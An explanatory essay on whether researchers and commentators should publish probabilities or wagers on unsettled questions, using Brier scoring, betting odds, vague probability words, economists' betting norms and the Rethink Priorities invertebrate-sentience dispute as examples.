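# Stating Bets on Uncertain Questions and Its Effect on How Readers Judge an Author's Reliability

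## What a stated bet tells a reader

A stated bet is a specific prediction that an author publishes on an unsettled question. It may be a probability, such as 70%, or a wager, in which the author stands to lose money or something else if the prediction is wrong. Reviewers, researchers and commentators who have studied a question without settling it must decide whether to publish a bet, and many prefer to call the evidence inconclusive. People disagree about whether that serves readers better than a number, and much of the disagreement is about how readers interpret predictions and how accurate the predictions are.

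Suppose an author has read a dozen small studies on whether free school breakfasts raise test scores. Some found a gain, some found nothing, and most had too few pupils to tell. A large trial will report in two years. The author leans towards thinking breakfasts help. The article could end with "the evidence is inconclusive", "breakfasts probably raise scores", "there is a 70% chance that the trial will find a gain", or an offer to bet $200 against anyone's $100 that the trial will find one.

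### What each ending commits the author to

The American philosopher C. S. Peirce held that anyone who asserts a proposition becomes responsible for it, with "a forfeit no smaller for being unnamed". The forfeit is usually a loss of standing. Boyd, who collects Peirce's scattered remarks in *Peirce on Assertion, Speech Acts, and Taking Responsibility*, argues that for Peirce, different speech acts make the speaker responsible for different propositions. The author likewise answers for something different in each of the four endings.

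An author who writes "the evidence is inconclusive" is describing the literature. A critic could prove that description wrong by producing good studies that the author missed, but no result of the trial could. The philosopher Timothy Williamson, quoted in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability*, distinguishes how probable a hypothesis is on present evidence from how strongly anyone believes it. The phrase therefore leaves out the author's own lean, and someone at 50% and someone at 65% could both write it in good faith. It does give some indication of the weight of evidence (how much evidence a belief rests on, whichever way that evidence points), which a bare percentage leaves out.

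"Probably true" is ambiguous, and only partly because readers attach different numbers to "probably". Benton and van Elswyk (2020), in *Hedged Assertion*, distinguish two uses of the word. If someone asks who left the party, "Jane probably left" is a weakened claim that Jane left, which is false if only Jack left. If someone asks who *probably* left, the same words are a claim about a probability, and the right way to dispute them is to argue that Jane's leaving was improbable. An author who writes that breakfasts probably work may therefore be claiming that they work, while taking less responsibility for the claim, or claiming only that the odds favour it. In the second case, the author can say after a disappointing trial that the claim was true at the time. The article may not show which was meant. Benton and van Elswyk also argue that hedges signal that the speaker does not know the thing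 claimed, which is why "Jane, I believe, left the party; indeed, I know that she did" sounds odd. A hedge therefore tells the reader that the author falls short of knowledge, but very little about how far short. According to van Elswyk's *Hedged testimony*, a hedge lowers the speaker's responsibility and also changes what the hearer has grounds to believe.

An author who writes "70%" commits to a number that others can score. It tells readers that the author is neither nearly sure nor without any idea. A single outcome can't refute it, since well-calibrated 70% forecasts fail three times in ten.

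A bet specifies how much the author will lose if the claim is wrong. Peirce noted that someone who asserts a claim almost always wants the hearer to go along with it, while someone who offers a bet hopes the hearer will take responsibility for the opposite claim. The $200 offer is therefore addressed to readers whom the article failed to persuade. It also requires the author to say how the bet will be settled, including which test will be used, how large a gain is needed, and what happens if the trial is cancelled. Contributors to the wiki of LessWrong, a discussion site with a culture of betting, call this step operationalizing a belief. The bet that results can test a slightly different claim from the original. An author might be 70% sure that breakfasts raise scores but only 60% sure that this particular trial will detect the effect.

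### What odds reveal about belief

A credence is a person's degree of belief in a claim, from 0 to 100%. The odds at which someone will bet put a bound on it. If the author's credence is *p*, the offer wins $100 with probability *p* and loses $200 with probability 1 − *p*, so the average gain in dollars is

100*p* − 200(1 − *p*) = 300*p* − 200.

An author who offers to stake $200 against $100 on a claim expects to break even if their credence in it is two in three. At 70% the author expects to gain $10, and at 60% to lose $20. An author who cares only about the money will make the offer only with a credence above two in three. A reader can't tell from the offer whether that credence is 70% or 95%, though at 95% the expected gain is $85. To find an upper limit, the reader would have to learn which odds the author turns down. If the same author would refuse to stake $400 against $100, their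 credence is between 67% and 80%.

The Italian probabilist Bruno de Finetti defined degree of belief in terms of betting. In the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's version of his definition, a person's degree of belief in an event is *p* if *p* is the price at which that person would either buy or sell a bet that pays one unit when the event happens. The breakfast author is in effect offering $200 for a ticket that pays $300 if the author is right, a price of two-thirds. De Finetti's definition also requires the author to be equally willing to sell at that price. Hardly anyone offers that in print, so a public wager gives only a lower bound on the author's degree of belief.

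The bound is also looser than the algebra suggests, because people value money differently, and some enjoy gambling while others dislike it. A person may also refuse to bet, or may bet to feign an opinion. De Finetti proposed keeping the prizes small so that differences in wealth would not distort the price, but the British philosopher Frank Ramsey had already noted that people may not bother about trifles. Immanuel Kant made a related point about the size of the stake in the *Critique of Pure Reason*, in a passage reprinted in Econlib's *Kant on Betting* (2014). A man who speaks with complete assurance may be happy to bet one ducat, and notice that he could be wrong only when somebody asks him to bet ten. The odds are the same in both cases, but the larger stake makes him think harder about them.

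Economists have argued over how much this matters. In *Bets and Beliefs* (2013), on the blog Marginal Revolution, Alex Tabarrok says that bets reveal beliefs "usually but not necessarily". The economics blogger Noah Smith, for example, bet with two people who each thought him an idiot, and arranged the bets so that he could not lose. Neither bet showed what Smith believed. Tabarrok replies that most personal bets have no offsetting bet elsewhere, and the breakfast wager surely has none. His co-blogger Tyler Cowen raises an objection that is harder to answer. He thinks people make small personal bets to express themselves, much as they cheer for a team. The sums involved make this plausible, since the author at 70% stands to gain only $10 on average, which is little compared with the pleasure of being seen to back one's views. An author who would pay $20 for that pleasure would make the same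 offer at 60%.

A cautious author who is 70% confident might still not stake the $200, simply because a reader who accepts the bet may know something the author doesn't, perhaps from a colleague on the trial. The usual advice on LessWrong is to accept an offered bet or revise the belief until the bet no longer looks profitable, but the same wiki page allows exceptions, such as doubt about whether the other side will pay. A refusal is therefore weak evidence of a low credence. An offer to bet gives readers better evidence than a printed "70%" that the author means the claim, but less information about how strongly the author believes it.

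### "I'd bet" without a stake

That last advantage depends on the offer being real. In March 2023 the forecaster Nuño Sempere checked how people use the word "bet" on the EA Forum, the discussion site of the effective altruism movement, where talk of probabilities is common. He did so because someone had offered to bet "all the money I have (literally not figuratively)" and then declined such a bet. *Use of “I’d bet” on the EA Forum is mostly metaphorical* reports that he searched the latest 5,000 comments for "bet" as a separate word and found 29 that contained it.

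Sempere printed all 29 passages. About half attach "I bet", "I'd bet" or something similar to a claim, as in "I bet we disagree a surprising amount". The rest concern roulette, prediction markets, or careers and projects that the writer thinks of as gambles. None names a stake or odds. Sempere concluded that people mostly meant the phrase metaphorically, though he published no count of real offers. The search covered only one forum over one period, and it would have missed anyone who wrote "wager" or "taking bets". The forum does contain genuine offers. For example, *Invitation for bets* proposed specific terms on whether revenue growth at the AI company Anthropic would slow, and asked for counteroffers.

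Sempere counts an offer to bet as real only if it specifies the odds, the amount and a way to settle it. He adds that an offer is a strong signal only if people sometimes accept such offers. In the replies to the forum copy of Sempere's post (2023), one reader explained that by "I'd bet" she meant only that a claim was at least 50.1% likely, and thought that most people meant the same. Others objected to policing ordinary speech. Sempere answered that he didn't accept such offers because he expected most people to back out, though he had not tested this. If the reader is right about common usage, a writer who ends an article with "I'd bet that breakfasts help" means only that they probably do.

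### Scoring a stated probability

A stated probability of 70% carries no built-in penalty if the event doesn't happen, but readers can check an author's probabilities against events once there are enough predictions to compare. An author is well calibrated if events happen about as often as the stated probabilities imply, so that about 70% of the claims given a 70% probability come true. Discrimination is the ability to give higher probabilities to events that happen than to those that don't. An author can have either without the other. In a field where 70% of hypotheses survive a large trial, someone who writes "70%" every time is perfectly calibrated but gives readers no information about which hypotheses are more likely to survive.

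The Brier score, which the meteorologist Glenn Brier proposed in 1950, responds to both. It is the squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 if the event happens, 0 if it does not), averaged over forecasts. Lower is better. An author who always says 50% scores 0.25 whatever happens, because the gap is always one half. An author who says 70% scores 0.09 when the event happens and 0.49 when it doesn't. If the 70% is calibrated, the average is

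0.7 × 0.09 + 0.3 × 0.49 = 0.21.

An author who has read the dozen breakfast studies and learned enough to justify moving from 50% to 70% improves the expected score by only 0.04, which is little for so much reading. On any single question, the author still has a 30% chance of scoring worse than someone who said 50%. Discriminating between stronger and weaker hypotheses improves the score more. If the author could correctly sort the field's hypotheses into a half that deserve 90% and a half that deserve 50%, the average score would fall to 0.17.

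An author can easily lose this gain by overstating their confidence. When events happen with frequency *p* and the author states *q*, the expected score is *p*(1 − *p*) + (*q* − *p*)². The first term reflects how uncertain the events are given what the author knows, and the second is a penalty for misstating that uncertainty. The penalty is zero only when *q* equals *p*, so an author who wants a good score should state the credence they actually hold. Overstating and understating by the same amount carry the same penalty. On questions where 70% is right, stating 90% and stating 50% both give an expected score of 0.25, so an author who overstates by twenty points scores no better than one who read nothing and stated 50%.

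### The author's accuracy and the reader's

People who argue about stated bets often confuse three things: how accurate the author is, how accurate readers think the author is (perceived reliability), and how accurate the readers' own beliefs become. The breakfast example shows that these are different.

A reader who starts at 40% on each of a series of questions where 70% is the right probability has an expected Brier score of 0.30. If the author writes "inconclusive" and the reader moves to 50%, the score improves to 0.25. If the author writes "70%" and the reader adopts it, the score improves to 0.21. This last reader treats the author as an expert in the formal sense set out in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, which is that on learning that the expert's probability is *x*, they make *x* their own, as most of us do with a weather forecast. Suppose the breakfast trial then finds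 nothing, and the reader decides that the author was wrong and skips the next article. The reader now considers the author less reliable, even though the author was well calibrated, and will start the next question at 40%.

An author who writes "95%" on all of these questions scores about 0.27, which is worse than always writing 50%. If readers find the confidence impressive and adopt the number, they see the author as more reliable, but those who would otherwise have said 50% go from a score of 0.25 to 0.27. These readers over-trust the author, because they give the prediction more weight than its accuracy warrants. But a reader who knows that this author always exaggerates, and lowers the 95% to 70%, scores 0.21, the same as a reader who believed the honest author.

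## The case for stating a bet

A reader who thinks an author's 95% is exaggerated can lower it to 70%, because the author gave a number. If the author had written that breakfasts "very likely" help, the reader would first have to guess what probability the phrase meant. Advocates of stating bets often begin with this difference. The best known are American economists, including Robin Hanson, Alex Tabarrok and Bryan Caplan. They argue that a bet forces an author to say exactly what the claim is, costs the author money if the claim is wrong, and discourages people from publishing claims they do not believe. An author can be precise without staking money, so part of their case also supports publishing a probability without a bet.

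### What probability words leave open

The CIA analyst Sherman Kent argued for precision long before the economists did. His *Words of Estimative Probability* describes an officer reporting on aerial photographs. The officer says there is a new airfield at a certain spot, it is almost certainly military, and the other side could easily lengthen its runways and possibly will. Anyone with a map can check the airfield, but the remark about the runways barely helps a listener who has to decide whether to prepare for longer ones.

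In 1951 American intelligence agencies issued estimates that called an attack on Yugoslavia that year "a serious possibility". Kent recounts in *Words of Estimative Probability* that a few days after one of these estimates came out, the chairman of the State Department's Policy Planning Staff, who had read it closely with his staff, asked him what odds the phrase stood for. Kent replied that his own estimate was pessimistic.

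Surveys suggest that people agree on what some expressions of probability mean but not others. In the best-known survey, about two dozen NATO officers who were used to reading intelligence reports translated such expressions into numbers. They agreed on some and differed widely on others, according to a summary of Mauboussin and Mauboussin's *If You Say Something Is "Likely," How Likely Do People Think It Is?*. The Mauboussins then put similar questions to 1,700 people from other backgrounds. *Vague Verbiage in Forecasting* reports that most of their answers for a "real possibility" ranged from about 20% to about 80%. David Wark's survey for the CIA, *The Definition of Some Estimative Expressions*, found general agreement on "probable" and a few equivalents, but much disagreement on other expressions. An author who writes "probable" is therefore less likely to be misunderstood than one who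 writes "a real possibility".

Vague wording can make a reader's forecast much less accurate. Suppose the right probability is 70% and the author writes that there is a "real possibility" that breakfasts help. A reader who takes this to mean 80% has an expected Brier score of 0.22, close to the best possible score of 0.21. A reader who takes it to mean 20% has an expected score of 0.46, but would have had 0.25 by ignoring the article and saying 50%.

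Vague words also protect whoever uses them. A pundit who says that something "could" happen can claim credit if it does and deny having predicted it if it doesn't. Shortly before Russia invaded Ukraine, the White House national security adviser Jake Sullivan called an invasion a "distinct possibility". Nobody could have faulted the phrase if Russia had not invaded.

Bets can require even more precision. When the economists Brad DeLong and Noah Smith bet on American inflation, they specified the exact price series, a rise of more than 5% over twelve months, a closing date in July 2015 and a condition on unemployment. *Inflation Hawks Unrepentant and Zombified Watch!* (DeLong, 2014) reprints the terms, which even cover how DeLong would pay if the pizzeria named in the bet had stopped accepting dollars. Caplan, in *What's In the Name?*, values bets partly because they "turn vague verbiage into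 precise statements" and partly because they reveal how much people really disagree about those statements. Sometimes people don't really disagree. Don Geddis, a commenter on Econlib, reports that friends who try to draw up a bet often discover that they had been talking past each other.

### Making error cost something

Hanson (1990), in *Could Gambling Save Science*, argued that universities and journals reward scholars for telling a good story that insiders like, and seldom for being right. A scholar who failed to get tenure gains little from being able to say "I told you so" years later. Hanson wanted a formal way for scholars to stake their reputations, and he found a precedent from about 1651. Chemical physicians, whom the established physicians kept out of the medical schools, proposed a wager in which each side would deposit 300 florins. They would take 200 or 500 poor people with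 fevers and pleurisies, divide them between the two sides by lot, and count the funerals. This design, meant to make the wager fair, was close to a modern randomised trial.

Hanson himself proposed a market he called idea futures. A bank sells a pair of coupons for $10. One pays $10 if a claim proves true and the other pays $10 if it proves false, so the bank takes no risk. Buyers trade the coupons separately. If the "true" coupon sells for $3.20, the traders are collectively giving the claim a 32% chance.

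Hanson's example is Alfred Wegener, the German meteorologist who published his theory of continental drift in 1915 and died an intellectual outcast in 1930, about three decades before geologists began to take the theory seriously. Hanson imagines Wegener offering a token bet at 1 to 4, risking one unit to win four. His colleagues would have learned that he thought he had at least a 20% chance of being vindicated. They could ignore or ridicule an article without risk, but to push the market odds back towards "impossible" they would have had to risk their own money. Hanson also wanted academics to attach at least token bets to their claims and someone to keep statistics on how well they did, which needs no market. The breakfast author's $200 offer works the same way even if nobody accepts it, because the trial can still publicly prove the prediction wrong.

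The Wegener story is invented, and its happy ending depends on geologists eventually agreeing. Hanson thinks most scientific controversies end in enough agreement to settle a bet, but he admits that people have social reasons for wanting to believe this, and he called for studies of past disputes to check. His idea has led to at least one real market. According to Marginal Revolution's *Gambling Can Save Science* (2015), a friend mentioned Hanson's paper over drinks to economists at the Stockholm School of Economics, who then set up a market on which psychology papers would fail to replicate.

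### Discouraging claims the author does not believe

Tabarrok argues in *A Bet is a Tax on Bullshit* (2012) that a bet costs a bluffer more than it costs a sincere author, so willingness to bet is a sign of honest belief. Suppose an author claims to be 95% confident that breakfasts help, and a sceptic asks them to bet at matching odds, risking $950 to win $50. An author who really is 95% confident expects to break even. One who is privately 70% confident expects to lose $250, and one who is privately 50% confident expects to lose $450.

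This tax applies only when someone asks for a bet, so Caplan wants a social rule that obliges people to respond. He proposed one in *The Bettor's Oath* (2012), modelled on an oath in the television series *Game of Thrones*. Its central promise is "When challenged, I will bet on my words, refine them, or recant." Those who take the oath also promise to give probabilities when asked, to state their reservations before a bet rather than after losing it, and never to shame a losing opponent. Caplan gave a 3% probability that something in the oath was wrong. A reader asked whether he would offer odds of 32 to 1, which is about what 3% implies.

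The freedom to refine or recant makes the rule milder than it sounds. An author challenged on "95%" can drop to 70% without penalty. When his fellow economist Tyler Cowen worried that the rule would become a tax on ideas, Caplan answered in *What Does the Betting Norm Tax?* that it taxes thinking aloud only when the thinker then refuses to back down in the face of constructive criticism. He hopes that people who exaggerate will fall silent, so that "serious thinkers" can find one another. The rule helps less with claims that no event will settle. One reader of the oath pointed out that many important opinions are about what would happen under some policy. If the government never adopts the policy, the bet is canceled.

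Caplan's kindness towards losers may make bluffing easier. When the economist Bob Murphy lost a bet on inflation in 2012 and onlookers gloated, Caplan wrote in *Hail Bob Murphy* (2012) that Murphy deserved far more respect than everyone who had claimed to know the future rate of inflation but bet nothing on it. Without some protection like this, few people would risk a public bet. But if losers keep their honour and the sums are small, it is hard to see what deters a bluffer. Commenters on Econlib (2016) made this complaint about Caplan himself. One put the stake in a recent five-year bet at $100, and another said that Caplan gets credit for insight when he wins and for courage when he loses.

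His defenders replied that even tiny stakes change how people talk. One described how hard it was to get odds of 10 to 1 on a $10 bet from people who had just said they were 100% certain. Tabarrok also wrote on Marginal Revolution that small bets change what people say, though the only evidence he mentioned was that small-stakes prediction markets work well. The $10 story fits his theory, but those people may have been reluctant simply because they disliked betting.

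### A number beside each published claim

Honest authors can also mislead readers. The nineteenth-century mathematician Augustus De Morgan thought that researchers might present a conclusion modestly at first and later use it as if it were a "moral certainty". He proposed that they attach a number to every claim to show how confident they were. An author who had printed "70%" beside a claim would then find it awkward to treat the claim as settled in later work.

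Journals do not usually ask for such numbers, so Johnny van Doorn and colleagues sent an anonymous questionnaire to 162 corresponding authors of articles and letters in *Nature Human Behaviour*, and received 31 complete replies. They describe the results in Bayesian Spectacles' *Strong Public Claims May Not Reflect Researchers' Private Convictions*. Each respondent rated how plausible the claim in their own article's title had seemed before they saw the data and how plausible it seemed afterwards, from 0 (they knew it was false) to 100 (they knew it was true). The median rose from 56 to 80, or from odds of about 1.3 to 1 to odds of 4 to 1. All 31 had become more confident, but not by much, and the typical author thought the data had roughly tripled the odds on the claim.

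The titles stated these claims flatly. Readers could not know that the median respondent would have put the chance that the claim was wrong at about one in five. Van Doorn and colleagues call the authors' private modesty excessive, and suggest that journals print the authors' probabilities on the first page, either for the claim or for a replication yielding a similar result. The replication probability would be the better bet to state, since someone can run the replication and score the prediction.

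Thirty-one replies can't show how authors in general think, or even how authors in this journal do. The other 131 didn't complete the questionnaire, and the median for the whole group would be 95 if all of them were privately at 95, or 50 if they were all at 50. Respondents also already knew the results when they had to recall what they had believed beforehand, and the slider they used started at 50, which may have pulled some answers towards the middle. The questionnaire didn't test whether the authors' ratings were well calibrated, so it can't show how much readers would gain from the numbers. It does show that some researchers who publish a claim without qualification are well short of certain about it.

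### When a weakly supported answer is worth giving

An author may feel it is improper to answer a question without knowing the answer. Most philosophers who write about assertion hold a similar view, that people should assert only what they know or have strong grounds to believe. Mandelkern and Dorst (2022), in *Assertion is Weak*, argue that ordinary speech follows a much looser rule.

Mandelkern and Dorst give the example of Liam, who is waiting for John to bring a takeaway. Liam thinks there is a 55% chance of Indian food, 25% of Chinese, 15% of Thai and 5% of Italian. If someone asks what John will bring, Liam can say "He'll bring Indian" and nobody will find it strange. They also think an assertion can be acceptable even when it is probably false. In another example, Claire holds 500 of the 2,000 tickets in an office lottery, and 1,500 colleagues hold one each. If someone asks who will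 win, a colleague can say Claire will, even though her chance is one in four. Mandelkern and Dorst expect some readers to object to this case, but say those readers can still accept most of the argument.

Their explanation is that speakers want to be both accurate and informative, and have to trade one against the other. Someone who cared only about accuracy would say that John will bring something for dinner, which is certain but useless. "Indian" might be false, but it rules out the alternatives. How much risk a speaker should accept depends on the conversation. If someone needs to deposit a cheque and asks whether the bank is open, a person who isn't sure should say "I think it's open" rather than "It's open".

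"The evidence on school breakfasts is inconclusive" is a little like "something for dinner". It is safe, but a head teacher who has to decide about breakfasts this year learns little from it. Mandelkern and Dorst, however, are writing about conversation, where the listener can ask a follow-up question and often has a fair idea of how much the speaker could know. Readers of a review have less to go on and may spend money based on what they read, so the bank example may be a closer comparison than the takeaway example.

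The argument also doesn't require authors to state a number. On Mandelkern and Dorst's account, a researcher who is 80% confident may assert a claim in a title without one, as the *Nature Human Behaviour* paper did. A number is useful because readers can't infer 80% from a flat assertion. Mandelkern and Dorst leave room for it, since they suggest that speakers must act as if certain while making an assertion but may admit doubt in the next sentence. A game show contestant who knows only that the Seven Years' War began in the 1700s can answer "1760" and then add that this is a guess. The war began in 1756, so the guess is wrong, but it is still much more useful than the century. The organisers of Arbital, a website for explaining ideas, asked contributors to do the same. In *Arbital members should state their beliefs clearly*, alexei (2016) writes that people who hold a belief weakly should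 state the strong, clear version and say that they are unsure, instead of retreating to a weaker claim.

### Bets that reveal little about belief

The case for wagers in particular assumes that people bet on what they believe. In *Bets do not (necessarily) reveal beliefs* (2013), Noah Smith argues that they don't always, using his own bets on inflation as an example. DeLong had given him 50 to 1 against inflation going over 5%. On its own, that bet would suggest that Smith put the chance above about 2%. But Smith had also bet Patrick Chovanec that inflation would stay below 5%, giving him 25 to 1. Together, the bets hid Smith's opinion because he could not lose overall. If inflation stayed below 5%, he would lose one pizza dinner and win another. If it went over, he would win the value of 50 dinners and pay out 25.

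This is less safe than it sounds, because the written terms with DeLong also required unemployment to average at least 6%. Unless Chovanec's bet had the same condition, high inflation with low unemployment would have cost Smith 26 dinners. Still, people can bet on an outcome they think is unlikely as insurance against it. Someone with savings in cash loses when prices rise, and might bet on inflation for that reason. Smith says he might bet on a politician he dreads, so that the winnings would be some consolation if that politician won. He made the DeLong bet largely for publicity and an excuse to eat pizza, and the Chovanec bet so that he could write blog posts about it. Even so, he endorses the idea of asking economists to bet.

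Caplan replies that hardly anyone behaves like this. In *Bets, Portfolios, and Belief Revelation* he argues that people keep their decisions in separate mental compartments. They may give inflation some thought when they choose investments, but they think about it a great deal when they bet on it. He adds in *Bets Beat the Market Epistemically* that investments are a poor substitute for bets as evidence of belief. A person who expects unemployment to fall to 4% has no reason to buy shares if the market expects the same. Caplan offers no data on how often people hedge their personal bets.

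Refusals to bet are harder to interpret. Caplan once called intellectuals who won't bet on their beliefs "tricksters, frauds, phonies, eels, and blowhards". The economist Scott Sumner explained on Econlib in December 2024 why this description doesn't fit him. Before that year's presidential election, he had written that Donald Trump had a 75% chance of winning, while by his recollection the betting markets had Trump at 60% to 65%. At a price in the middle of that range, he would have expected to make $20 on a stake of $100, which he didn't think was worth the trouble of opening an account. A stake large enough to matter would have been partly his wife's money, and he is averse to risk. These reasons for declining a bet don't excuse an author from stating a probability, and Sumner had published his, which anyone could score after the election.

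### Looking partisan

A wager can also damage the reputation it is meant to support. In the last days of the 2012 American presidential campaign, the statistician Nate Silver gave Barack Obama a 75% to 80% chance of winning on his *New York Times* blog. Joe Scarborough, a television host and former Republican congressman, said that anyone who thought the race was not a toss-up was an ideologue. Silver offered him a bet on Twitter. If Obama won, Scarborough would give $1,000 to the Red Cross, and if Mitt Romney won, Silver would. Silver later raised the sum to $2,000.

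Margaret Sullivan, the *New York Times* public editor, assessed the paper's journalism on behalf of readers. In *Under Attack, Nate Silver Picks the Wrong Defense* (2012), she defended Silver's reasoning about the election but objected to his offer to bet on it. She argued that the offer was inappropriate for someone whom the public saw as a *Times* journalist, and that it was "giving ammunition to the critics" who wanted to portray him as a partisan trying to influence the result.

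Rieder (2012), in *Score This One for Nate Silver*, asked why backing a prediction with cash should be any more partisan than making it. Silver's standing already depended on the forecast, and everyone would soon know if he had been wrong. Rieder also noticed that Scarborough meant the popular vote was close, while Silver meant Obama was likely to win the electoral college. They might have discovered this difference if they had negotiated the terms of a bet.

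Sullivan still had a point about this particular offer. Silver would lose $1,000 if Romney won and gain no money if Obama did, which gave him a small financial interest in an Obama victory. Tabarrok proposed that Silver accept either side of the bet at the odds his model implied. He thought it would be even better for the *Times* to bet part of Silver's salary at those odds, choose the side at random, and tell him which side he had only after the election. Silver would then have no financial reason to prefer either candidate, and Tabarrok thought he would care a great deal about accuracy.

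The second claim is weaker than Tabarrok suggests. At a forecast of 80%, a ticket that pays $1,000 if Obama wins costs $800. If a coin decides whether Silver buys or sells it, his average gain is zero whatever Obama's true chance is, because his expected gain as the buyer would equal his expected loss as the seller. A bad forecast only makes his results more variable. (For a ticket that pays $1, the variance of his winnings is exactly his expected Brier score.) The scheme therefore rewards accuracy only if he dislikes risk. Letting critics choose the side would give him a stronger incentive, since a well-informed critic could expect to profit if he misstated the odds, but it would also give him a stake in the result again, on whichever side his critics left him.

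Dean Starkman, in the Columbia Journalism Review, took a middle position. He thought a newspaper could reasonably keep rules that distinguish it from the rest of the internet, and that most people agreed columnists should not make a habit of betting. He also reported that almost all of the hundreds of comments on Sullivan's post, and of the many reactions elsewhere, supported Silver. The commenters were self-selected, so we can infer little from them about the hostile critics Sullivan had in mind. Neither side had evidence on whether the offer made readers trust Silver less. Sullivan objected to the wager but not to his publishing a probability.

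### Betting on one's own research

The financial interest is more serious when the bettor's own work will help settle the question. The anonymous bloggers at Slime Mold Time Mold argued that environmental contaminants, with lithium a leading suspect, caused the modern rise in obesity. The husband of one of their critics publicly challenged them to bet up to $1,000 on the theory. They declined, saying that the bet would give them a financial reason to withhold findings against the theory.

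The critic later reminded the authors that the offer still stood. One defender of the refusal noted that $1,000 was more than the roughly $800 a month the authors received from supporters, and the critic said he was happy to bet less. Another commenter thought the incentive would exist even with smaller sums, and doubted that fixing the rules in advance would remove it. People reading widely to understand a hard question can't easily register criteria for success before they start, as a clinical trial can. On this view, the refusal wasn't strong evidence of how confident the authors were.

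Advocates of betting can point out that the authors already had a reason to protect the theory, since their reputation depended partly on it, but that is a poor argument for adding another. A better reply is that researchers can bet after an experiment instead of before it. In Hanson's imaginary example, a laboratory spends about $300,000 measuring the mass of the neutrino, a subatomic particle, while a betting market gives a 4% chance that the mass is above a certain level. The experiment puts the chance at no more than 0.1%. The laboratory quietly bets against a high mass, publishes its result, and makes $400,000 as the market moves toward its estimate. Because it bets after seeing the result, it profits only by making the result known. It still has a motive to exaggerate how solid the experiment was, and Hanson relies on other traders to be suspicious.

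The bloggers would have been betting during their research, when money could still affect what they looked for and reported. The breakfast author is in a better position, having finished reading the existing studies and having no part in the trial that will settle the bet. A member of the trial's own team could publish a probability before the results came in and leave the betting to others. That would remove the financial incentive, but some pressure would remain, since a contrary result would still embarrass a researcher who had publicly stated a probability of 90%.

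## The case for calling inconclusive evidence inconclusive

The case against stating a bet starts with how readers use numbers, while advocates of stated bets worry mostly that authors will be vague or exaggerate. If readers rely too heavily on any number a researcher prints, even an honest 70% can mislead them. An author who hasn't settled a question may then do better to say so and leave the number out.

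### The argument in steps

The argument runs as follows:

1. Readers over-trust researchers' predictions.
2. Studying an unsettled question does little to improve a researcher's forecast on it.
3. So a stated bet moves readers further than it should.
4. "The evidence is inconclusive" reports what the study found, without pushing readers further than the study warrants.

The first two claims are empirical, and researchers can test them by running experiments and scoring old forecasts. The third follows from the first alone, by the definition of over-trust. The fourth is partly empirical, because it assumes readers understand "inconclusive" as the author means it.

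Readers who move too far toward an author's number can still end up more accurate than if they hadn't moved. Suppose readers start at 50% on school breakfasts, the author prints "70%", and they adopt it. If the author's reading justifies only 55%, their expected Brier score is 0.27, worse than the 0.25 they would have scored by staying at 50%. If the reading justifies 65%, they still overshoot, but they score 0.23. The break-even point is 60%. Over-trust alone therefore doesn't show that the number did harm. The argument also depends on the claim about study, because the less an author learns from studying a question, the closer the justified number will be to where readers began.

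Few of the people who argue for withholding numbers accept all four claims, as one well-documented dispute shows.

### The Rethink Priorities dispute

Between May 2018 and June 2019, a four-person team at Rethink Priorities, a research organisation within the effective altruism movement, investigated whether invertebrates are sentient (roughly, whether they can feel pleasure or pain). The team looked for 53 features that might indicate consciousness in 18 groups of organisms. Two members wanted to publish probabilities, but the other two thought this was a bad idea. They compromised by agreeing to publish an unofficial article some months after the project ended, in which each member could explain their reasoning and give numbers if they wished. Waldhorn, Davis and colleagues published it in 2019.

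Jason Schukraft argued against giving numbers at that stage. He thought a probability for one species of fruit fly wouldn't help anyone choose a project, since real projects would affect insects in general. Even a sound figure for insects would be of little use to someone who didn't know how much an insect's life matters compared with a bird's. He also expected readers to skip the reasoning and paste the numbers into cost-effectiveness calculations, and "caveats don't fit into spreadsheets". Finally, he worried that biologists and neuroscientists, whose help the organisation needed, would take the organisation less seriously. He reacted that way himself to overly precise forecasts. If he read that Latin America had a 16% chance of dominating the plant-based seafood market by 2025, he would suspect the author of underestimating the question's complexity.

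Schukraft's worry about spreadsheets is a version of the claim that readers over-trust predictions. But he thought he had learned something from studying the subject. He expected his estimates to be better than those of the average member of the effective altruism community, and he urged people working on the subject to keep a private record of their own. This makes his position harder to defend in one respect, because a reader with a spreadsheet has to enter some number, and by his own reckoning the average community member's guess would be worse than his. His case has to rest on his other points, including that nobody can check whether a probability of sentience is well calibrated.

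Daniela Waldhorn also declined to give numbers. She thought the field was too immature for them to be informative, and feared they would make the problem look simpler than it is and further research seem less necessary. Instead, she sorted the organisms into ordered categories and wrote out criteria for each. Octopuses were the only invertebrates she rated "very probably yes". She put honey bees, crabs, crayfish and fruit flies under "probably yes", ants, spiders and cockroaches under "possibly yes", sea hares under "possibly no", and earthworms, moon jellyfish and the roundworm *C. elegans* under "probably no". She warned that the steps between categories might not be equal. Readers still learn much more from her ranking than they would from "inconclusive", for example that she considers honey bees more likely to be conscious than jellyfish.

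Peter Hurford replied that researchers owe readers the clearest conclusions they can give, and that numbers make disagreements more precise. He hoped that plenty of warnings, and seeing colleagues disagree, would stop readers from giving his opinion too much weight. He warned that he was no expert, had no particular reason to think his probabilities were well calibrated, and wasn't sure they captured his views. He also wanted to show how the research had changed his mind, but he had not recorded his earlier probabilities and had to reconstruct them from memory.

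Marcus Davis published ranges as well as best guesses. He did so to make his reasoning transparent, and he thought it "probably foolhardy" to put anyone's point estimates straight into a cost-effectiveness analysis. He trusted his ranking of the animals more than the numbers themselves. For many invertebrates, he said, a number was largely a forecast of what future studies might reveal. The answers that the three gave for five groups of organisms show how far they differed:

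| Organism | Waldhorn | Davis's range | Hurford |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fruit flies | Probably yes | 5% to 50% | 30% |
| Sea hares | Possibly no | about 0.001% to 5% | 5% |
| Moon jellyfish | Probably no | about 0% to under 1% | under 3% |
| *C. elegans* | Probably no | about 0% to under 1% | under 2% |
| Plants | Very probably no | about 0% to 0.000001% | under 1% |

Waldhorn and Hurford had worked on the same project, but she thought fruit flies were probably conscious and he put the chance at 30%. Readers can see this disagreement only because he gave a number. The table also gives some support to Schukraft. Davis's upper figure for plants is one in a hundred million, and he admitted he had no basis for choosing between such tiny probabilities. He said he was in effect estimating the chance that nearly everything he understood about sentience was wrong.

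Davis conceded more about the limits of study than Schukraft did, but published anyway. The team disagreed about whether warnings work. Hurford thought they would deter readers from relying on the numbers, while Schukraft thought readers would ignore the warnings, but neither offered evidence of how readers behave.

### What a bare percentage hides

Davis's ranges gave readers some idea of the weight of evidence, which a single best guess leaves out. The economist John Maynard Keynes called this the weight of an argument in *A Treatise on Probability* (1921). New evidence may raise or lower a probability, but it always adds weight. Keynes admitted he wasn't sure how important the idea was.

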